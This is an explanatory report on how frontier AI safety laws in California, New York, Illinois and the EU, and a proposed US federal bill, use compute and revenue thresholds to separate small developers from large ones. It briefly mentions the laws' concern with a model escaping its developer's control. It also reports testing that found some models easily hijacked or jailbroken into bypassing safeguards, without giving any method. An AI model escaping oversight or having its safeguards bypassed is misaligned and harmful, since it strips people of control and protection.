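# How AI regulation treats smaller and newer frontier developers

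## Why AI safety laws separate large developers from small ones

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable AI models, rather than the far larger number that use them. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is in committee in the House of Representatives.

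These rules mostly agree on what a developer should do. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four recurring demands: write a safety plan, publish it, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the danger. The rules disagree about which developers, models and harms to cover. Some developers earn billions of dollars a year, while others have rich investors but no customers, or are a handful of engineers reworking a model that someone else paid to train. Legislators in the United States have decided that these developers should not all have the same obligations to the public.

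### The terms the laws use

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that other products can build on. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is typical of the American laws. It covers models that a developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude qualify, but a program that only reads chest X-rays does not, even if it is very accurate.

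Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American laws all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 25,000 such chips running without a break would take 46 days. Few developers had reached the threshold when California's law passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside estimates that only a few models had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

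These laws aim to prevent catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. In Illinois it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Providing information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The definition therefore excludes biased hiring software and leaked medical records. CSIS notes that the EU also covers violations of rights and environmental harm.

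Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer; the Illinois definition includes a person who "initiates the training". In California, New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below that figure are called small frontier developers here. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, a fairly short document on its intended uses and restrictions. Only the large ones must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

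### How company size entered the rules

American AI safety laws distinguish developers by size because of an argument about the burden of regulation. The definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on company size, and 51 deaths are just as bad when the model came from a startup. California's two attempts at a law show how the distinction arose.

The earlier attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, had no revenue test. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut the model down completely, hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for repeat violations.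 Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the burden it would impose and argued that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took the opposite approach on that point. It kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, and added the $500 million revenue test for its main duties, so it reaches fewer companies than SB 1047 would have. Singer and Phillips-Robins say the law is meant to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, and the law draws on that report, so this is close to an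 insider's account.

New York's lawmakers made a similar change. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that this could cover a different set of companies from California's law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed uses the $500 million revenue threshold instead, so a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little no longer has the fullest duties.

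The FRONTIER Act's sponsors in Congress argue for regulating AI developers in tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The table lists the main rules in order of date, with their status in December 2026.

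| Rule | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Any general-purpose model; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations or by designation | In force; general-purpose model duties began in August 2025 |
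| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Never law; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in prior-year revenue | Law; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in prior-year revenue | Law; signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
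| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in prior-year revenue | Law; signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations; "large" tier above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months; "very large" tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill; in House committees since 23 July 2026 |

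The state dates come from two law firms' client notes, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) for SB 53 and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) for SB 315. The last row is the most likely to change. Its figures come from the bill as introduced, which was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the same day, according to LegiScan's tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor, released a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to come, according to a notice from Targeted News Service.

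The 10^26 figure began with the executive order, and CSIS credits it as the inspiration for the state bills. The figure is still in use almost two years after the order ended.

### Four kinds of smaller developer

"Startup" covers companies that the tests in the table treat quite differently.

Some well-funded laboratories have little or no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors pay for its computing, and it has few if any customers. If a laboratory like this began a training run above 10^26 operations, California would immediately treat it as a frontier developer. It would remain a small one until its annual revenue passed $500 million, which might never happen, or might happen long after it had trained an extremely capable model.

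Mistral AI, a Paris startup, trains its own large language models and sells access to them, along with a chat assistant. A revenue test eventually covers a company like this because its sales grow as it succeeds, so the lighter treatment lasts only while the company is young. Mistral is also subject to the EU's rules, which have no exemption for small companies and set the threshold for systemic risk at a tenth of the American figure.

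Other companies never train a large model from scratch. They take an open model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and train it a little further for their own purposes. Nous Research, an American company, built much of its Hermes series this way from Meta's Llama models. The extra training costs a tiny fraction of what Meta spent. Depending on how one reads the definitions, the adapter may have to count the computing operations Meta used in training as its own, which could make even a very small firm a frontier developer.

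DeepSeek, a Chinese startup in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes the weights of its models, so they reach American users whether or not the company does business in the United States. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models would not meet California's compute threshold. China's main rules instead depend on whether a company offers a service to the public.

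### Two errors

A law is over-inclusive when it binds a firm that poses little risk, and under-inclusive when it misses a firm that poses a lot of risk.

Compute thresholds can be over-inclusive because the compute used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A startup might use more than 10^26 operations on a general model that is poor at biology and hacking, perhaps because the training was inefficient or the company had removed hazardous material from the data. The startup would still have to meet the law's requirements for frontier developers. Complying takes staff time and lawyers' fees, and new companies could also find it harder to raise money if investors avoid those that might one day cross the threshold.

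DeepSeek is the usual example of under-inclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its models and found them far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking (in which an outsider takes over an AI agent's task) and to jailbreaking (in which a user gets a model to bypass its safeguards). Singer and Phillips-Robins use this to argue that a model below the threshold is not necessarily free of risk. The evidence is good but limited, because the harm that weak safeguards allow depends on what the model can do, and a model that is easy to jailbreak poses a catastrophic risk only if it has dangerous capabilities. Their other argument seems to me stronger in the long run, so long as training methods keep improving. If they do, developers will need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability, and the dangerous models of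 the future may be trained with fewer than 10^26. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, also reduces the number of operations needed.

Each condition that a developer must meet before a law applies excludes some firms. A law that requires several conditions at once therefore misses more of the dangerous cases than a law that requires any one of them, though it also covers fewer harmless ones. California, New York and Illinois apply their fullest duties only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act bill adds AI spending as a further condition. Under the bill, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would fall outside the "large" tier because it lacked the required $50 million in revenue. In the EU, a model can enter the systemic-risk category either by passing 10^25 operations or by being designated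 by regulators, and CSIS notes that regulators may designate smaller models.

Weighing the errors against each other requires quantities that nobody has measured well. Suppose, for illustration, that the full duties cost a small frontier developer $2 million a year and cut its chance of causing a $1 billion disaster by a tenth. They would pay for themselves only if that chance were above 2 percent a year without them. Counting the value of lives lost would lower that break-even chance. If the paperwork doesn't change how the company behaves, the duties never pay for themselves, however high the chance of disaster. Disagreements about exempting startups are often about these quantities.

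Lawmakers have left some room to change later which developers their laws cover. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions need updating, though the legislature has to adopt any change. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a Commerce Department official review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but the official could only raise them. Raising them could release firms that turned out to be harmless. If better methods made dangerous abilities possible with a cheaper training run, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

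## Counting training compute

The American laws and the EU AI Act leave each developer to estimate how many operations it uses to train its model. The developer usually has to do this before training ends, because some duties begin when training starts. Developers use two methods, both simple enough to do on paper.

### Two ways to make the estimate

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token goes through the model twice. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, and in the backward pass the computer works out how each parameter (another name for a weight) should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. Together they give the first formula:

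Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing AI models use, calculates the training compute of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in its table *Compute-intensive models*. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half the American one.

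The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few blocks of the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, counts only the active blocks for these models. The difference can determine whether a law covers a company. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. If only a tenth of its parameters were active for each token, it would need 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold but not the American one.

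The second formula starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. The European Commission (2025) gives an example in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation, the training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

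A startup that rents its chips can estimate training compute from the chip hours on its cloud bill. When Epoch AI knows a model's design, it prefers to count operations from that, because estimates from chip hours usually depend on a guess about utilisation. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was slightly over 10^25. California's definition of a frontier model includes no margin for error.

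### What it costs to reach the thresholds

An H100 running at 40 percent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. The earlier figure of 46 days for 25,000 chips assumed that they ran at peak speed throughout. At the more realistic 40 percent, they would need 116 days.

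The estimate is sensitive to utilisation and price. At a price of $2, 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million at 50 percent utilisation and $187 million at 30 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, a price of $3 would bring the cost to $208 million. Newer chips do more work per hour but also rent for more, so the cost of a run depends on the price per operation. If that price fell by 30 percent a year, the $140 million run would cost $48 million three years later, making the legal threshold easier for a startup to reach.

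A startup that has raised $300 million would have to spend nearly half of it on a single training run to reach 10^26 operations, and it would first have to work out what to train. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts. They don't show how they reached the figure, and they are arguing against cost and compute thresholds for a firm that invests in startups. If 90 percent is right for this startup, only $30 million is left for the final run, which buys about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would put the company over the EU's threshold and far below the American one.

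For the largest laboratories, the same run is a minor expense. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, $140 million is less than a day and a half of spending. A compute threshold is therefore also a test of wealth to some extent, although it applies equally to a company with high sales and one that has just raised a lot of money.

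### What goes into the total

The three American state laws use almost the same counting rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training rewards the better ones. The New York State Senate text and the Illinois bill as engrossed repeat the California wording.

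The total is cumulative, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and later added 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it would have a frontier model, even though neither stage alone reached 10^26. California also counts the operations that a developer intends to use, so a startup can become a frontier developer when it begins a training run, even if it never finishes.

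Unlike the European Commission's guidelines for the EU threshold, the statutes don't list what else counts toward the total. Comparing the two shows where an American startup would have to guess.

| Computing used for | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Making private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Yes | Not specified |
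| Making synthetic data that is publicly available | No | Not specified |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled | No | Not specified; New York deleted a rule on distilled models |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes | Unclear when another firm trained them |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | Not specified |
| Safety testing and other evaluation | No | Not specified |

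Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another AI model, can make the largest difference to the total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and must count the computing for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. If the two models are the same size, a developer that keeps one sample in ten uses 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 it uses on training. A model trained only on such data would have a total more than four times what the first formula gives, so an apparent 3 × 10^25 would become 1.3 × 10^26. Both figures are over the EU's threshold, but in California the difference could decide whether the company is a frontier developer. The California statute's phrase "the original training run" doesn't obviously cover data that the company generated beforehand,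 but the statute lists only what the total "shall include", so other computing could count too.

Distillation is the cheapest way to build a capable model. As first passed, New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule that could cover models distilled from a frontier model. The amended law dropped that rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Without it, it would be hard to argue that a New York startup must count the compute used to train the larger model. The EU also leaves out that compute, but if the startup keeps the larger model's outputs private, it must count the compute used to generate them. Startups often buy those outputs from a company that doesn't disclose the size of its model, and then they can only guess how much compute to count.

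A 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek shows how much depends on this choice. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked solutions from its own, much larger reasoning model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the research and development behind the model, at both Meta and DeepSeek, cost closer to $1 billion. The first formula gives a similar answer for the final run. If each solution were 2,000 tokens long, the run would take 8.4 × 10^20 operations, or about $1,200 at the prices used above. Appenzeller and Perault object that a law which added everything together would burden startups for using methods that make entry cheaper. The opposite worry is that a law which counted only the final run would treat a capable model as a trivial one.

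California's and New York's laws don't make clear whether a company that retrains another firm's model must count the computing power used to train the original. The counting rule covers the original run as well as later changes, which suggests that it must. But both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, and the company retraining the model used very little. Leaving out the original run seems the better reading because it follows the definition of who is bound, though a court could accept either. In New York, the question affects only companies that retrain the weights. Those that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).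 *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the California law, raises a related problem with that law, which requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but doesn't make clear who owes it when an unrelated company did the modifying.

So far, it matters less than it might whether a firm must count the compute used to train a model it adapts. A firm such as Nous Research that adapts Llama 3.1 could count Meta's entire run and still be at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold. Counting the original run would make it a frontier developer only if the open weights it started from had themselves taken close to 10^26 operations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the EU's separate test for firms that modify a model, which is whether they used more than a third of the original model's compute.

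Compute used in discarded runs may also go uncounted. The Commission excludes compute that helped only through what people learned from it. The American phrase "original training run" is singular, which suggests the same exclusion. On that reading, a laboratory could use 3 × 10^26 operations on experiments and 9 × 10^25 on training its final model without becoming a frontier developer.

### How many models have crossed

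In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok-3, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Some guides to these laws still state that no model has passed 10^26.

Epoch AI has also published a list of 33 models above 10^25 from 12 developers, covering releases up to about mid-2025. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta and xAI made two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. The other six came from three startups, with two each from Mistral, Inflection AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Some small companies had therefore already trained models above the EU's threshold by the time its duties for general-purpose models began.

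Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3 is clearly above it, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have used less, since its central estimate is 1.5 × 10^26 and its range starts at 5 × 10^25. A more recent overview from Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, and finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

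Some of these outside estimates are rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI names 22 further models that it believes are below 10^25 but that might be above it. A regulator with the power to request records could make much more accurate estimates than a rival or journalist could.

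The counts will have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts each large training run once, so a base model and a reasoning model later built from it count as one. After Illinois passed its law, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still described the number above the threshold as "a handful". Either growth has been nearer the low scenario or developers have become less open about their models, and it is hard to tell which from outside estimates. In both cases, fewer companies are bound than there are models above the threshold, because one company may have developed several of them.

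### Compute as a measure of danger

Legislators chose training compute because, for most of the past decade, models trained with more of it were more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Three developments have since weakened the link between training compute and capability.

Training has become more efficient. Epoch AI's list includes a model from Aramco and none from DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's models were among the most capable open ones at the time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) than for that of the weaker GPT-4.5. Grok 4 had the largest pretraining run of any model at that point but was not markedly better than its smaller competitors. These pretraining comparisons are weaker evidence against the American laws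 than they appear, because those laws also count reinforcement learning. Companies had moved much of their computing into that later stage, so GPT-5's statutory total may have been closer to GPT-4.5's than the pretraining figures suggest.

Distillation and fine-tuning also make a model's own training compute a weaker guide to its ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

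The newest problem is inference, the computing a model does each time it answers. By working through a problem at length, or trying it many times and keeping the best result, a reasoning model can perform like one with a much larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold rules and found that none of them counts this computing. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length. That hundredfold gap is illustrative, not measured, but Epoch AI ran into the same effect in practice. It declined to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from benchmark scores because o1 relies so heavily on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that regulators should count inference as well. However, a developer can't know before release how much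 inference a model will use, since that depends on what customers later do. Heavy inference also costs the user money on every attempt, which limits some kinds of misuse but would hardly deter a government or a rich criminal group.

All three developments favour small companies. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, or roughly $15 million of chip time at today's prices. Open models are already close behind closed ones in cyber ability, a dangerous field. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The finding doesn't include GLM-5.3's training compute, so whether the model falls under any threshold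 is unknown from this evidence, but it does show that an ability once limited to a few closely watched laboratories can be available for anyone to download within months.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, but accept that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened. They still think compute is the best measure available before a model is released, since a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tends to pick out the companies with the most money. Tests of dangerous abilities require a finished model. Heim and Koessler made the standard case for thresholds a year earlier in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute should decide which models regulators look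 at, and evaluations should decide what the developer must then do. On this view, flagging a harmless model by mistake imposes little burden, because the model passes its evaluation and needs no further scrutiny.

That defence fits the EU's law better than the American ones. California does not exempt a startup if an evaluation finds its model harmless, and its regulators cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Covering a harmless startup adds little burden, since a small developer's report is short, but missing a dangerous one could do great harm if efficiency keeps improving.

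The defence also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than models above a fixed level of ability. Legislators would then have to keep raising it, because a threshold of 10^26 will cover more than 200 models by 2030 if Epoch AI's projection holds, many of them long out of date. A legislator who worries about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, has to lower the threshold as training such a model takes less compute. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which suits the first aim and rules out the second. A startup that reproduces last year's most dangerous model with a tenth of the compute would fall below the threshold whether it rises with the frontier or stays fixed.

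## Revenue, training cost and research spending as tests of size

A compute threshold classifies AI models, so lawmakers who want to spare small companies also need a way to classify developers. They first used the cost of training and then revenue. Some scholars prefer a company's yearly spending on AI research, which the FRONTIER Act bill combines with revenue.

### Training cost

Legislators added the $100 million cost condition to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, in a later amendment. Critics had warned that computing gets cheaper every year, so a compute threshold alone would cover more and more ordinary companies (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). The bill required developers to make a reasonable estimate of the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own data centres couldn't report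 a lower cost than a startup that rented its chips (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

At the rental prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the $100 million condition would have made little difference at first. If prices then fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost $98 million after one year. After three years, $100 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would have covered only models above that level. The bill also raised the $100 million figure each year with inflation. The cost test would therefore have raised the compute threshold automatically, exempting startups that were catching up with older models.

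SB 1047 had a separate rule for companies that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That much computing costs about $42 million at the same prices, so here too the dollar threshold would have mattered only if prices had fallen steeply.

New York's original RAISE Act set one cost threshold for models and another for companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if training it cost more than $5 million.

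That $5 million threshold applied only to distilled models, although Perault of a16z described it in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* as the bill's threshold for each model. The company also had to pass the $100 million total, so the lower figure was less of a threat to startups than it might seem. A startup that distilled one model for $6 million would have had no obligations under the bill, and would have needed 17 such models to become a large developer. The clause mainly affected companies that had already paid for a full frontier model, because it brought their smaller distilled models under the same rules.

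New York dropped the cost tests for political and practical reasons. Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's exact wording, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and legislators bargained some stricter provisions back in. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry and that the stated aim was a "unified benchmark" shared with California. A company that operates in both states now has to work out its size only once. The text Hochul signed in December 2025 still contained the cost tests because lawmakers had reportedly agreed to amend it in the new year, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. Hochul signed the amendment, with its $500 million revenue test, on 27 March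 2026.

### Revenue

SB 53 originally had no revenue test, and in early July 2025 it applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By 11 September the threshold was $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists this increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns, including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

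The September version was stricter in one way. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July amendment, which bound only large developers, but it has the lighter set under the final law. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained from the change, because they went from full duties to light ones.

In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature described the aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold of 10^26 operations already excludes most of these companies. The revenue test matters only for companies above that threshold, which in 2025 were at the frontier almost by definition. This will change as more companies pass the threshold with models that are no longer the most advanced.

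#### The calendar

Because the state laws classify frontier developers by their gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, a developer can move between the small and large tiers only on 1 January, unless it merges with another company. Startups usually describe their sales by run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the previous year's revenue.

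a16z cites a company that reached a run rate of $500 million after about 15 months of selling its product, with only tens of employees. Suppose that a laboratory grows this fast with a model above 10^26 operations. It makes its first sale on 1 January 2027, its monthly revenue rises in equal steps, and it releases a new frontier model every January and July.

| Year | Revenue that year | Tier that year | Frontier models released |
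|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $217 million | Small (no revenue in 2026) | 2 |
| 2028 | $617 million | Small ($217 million in 2027) | 2 |
| 2029 | $1.02 billion | Large, from 1 January ($617 million in 2028) | 2 |

The laboratory reaches the $500 million run rate in March 2028 and enters the large tier nine months later, on 1 January 2029. By then it has released four frontier models under the lighter duties, and its run rate is $800 million. If it had made its first sale six months later, in July 2027, its 2028 revenue would have been $417 million, and it would have stayed small until 1 January 2030. By then it would have released five models under the lighter duties, and its run rate would have been $1 billion.

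a16z's complaint is that a company of this kind would share a compliance category with Google and Microsoft. That is true only if it has also trained a model above 10^26 operations, which a company can avoid by building its product on someone else's model. Even then, the calendar gives it most of a year or more after it reaches the run rate to hire a lawyer.

Companies can also move down a tier. If a developer's revenue fell to $450 million in 2029, it would become a small frontier developer in January 2030, even if it was still selling its most capable model.

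#### Affiliates

The $500 million threshold counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. California's law defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The New York State Senate (2026) copied this definition into the RAISE amendment. A research laboratory with no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. An oil company or bank with that much revenue would be in the large tier as soon as it began training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

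This rule stops a company from staying under the revenue threshold by putting its research in one firm and its sales in another. It could also affect startups whose founder controls more than one business. If two such companies each earned $300 million and one of them trained a frontier model, that company would count as large. Most venture investors hold minority stakes, so their other companies' revenue wouldn't normally count. But the law doesn't define control, so it's unclear how it would treat an investor with 40 percent of the shares and the right to block major decisions.

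California's definitions don't explain "gross revenues" either. A startup that sells $600 million of access through a cloud company's marketplace, and gives the cloud company a fifth, could report $600 million or $480 million depending on how it accounts for the sales. Unlike SB 1047's cost figures, the $500 million threshold doesn't rise with inflation. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in 2035 would be worth $372 million in 2025 dollars, so the test will gradually cover smaller companies unless the legislature changes it.

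### The venture investors' case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault recommend revenue as the test of size. They reject training cost partly because several companies may contribute to the same model. They describe a developer that spends $10 million on fine-tuning with data that cost another developer $40 million to produce, and ask how much the resulting model cost. Merging models or using one to judge another's answers makes the cost even harder to determine. A startup that builds on an open model often has no way to find out what that model's developers spent.

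Their other main argument against cost rests on their estimate that 90 percent of spending comes before the final training run. They say that if a law counts research as well as the final run, even a $100 million threshold will cover small companies that are trying to keep up. But the New York bill counted only the cost of computing for "the final training run", so a startup that spent $500 million on a model, nine-tenths of it on experiments and data, would have reported $50 million. If the 90 percent estimate is right, New York's cost test would have reached fewer startups than its $100 million figure suggests.

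Perault also objected that the New York total had no time limit, so every startup would eventually pass it. Appenzeller said some of the firm's companies had reached $100 million within a year. Perault's criticism was fair, but only frontier models counted towards the total, so a startup that neither trained a model with more than 10^26 operations nor distilled one from such a model would have stayed at zero.

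The positive case for revenue is stronger. Appenzeller described a typical AI startup in the firm's portfolio as perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background, who spend much of their investors' money on computing. Writing an impact report would slow such a company substantially. By the time a company earns half a billion dollars a year, it usually has lawyers and accountants, so more regulation is "a speed bump" rather than fatal. Companies also calculate their revenue anyway.

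Appenzeller and Perault accept that the level of a threshold matters as much as what it measures. They criticise a Colorado proposal that exempted only developers with revenue under $5 million, and say a $100 billion cut-off proposed in Texas would probably separate startups from the largest companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic both earned far less than $100 billion in 2025, so the Texas cut-off would have exempted two of the main companies that frontier laws are meant to cover.

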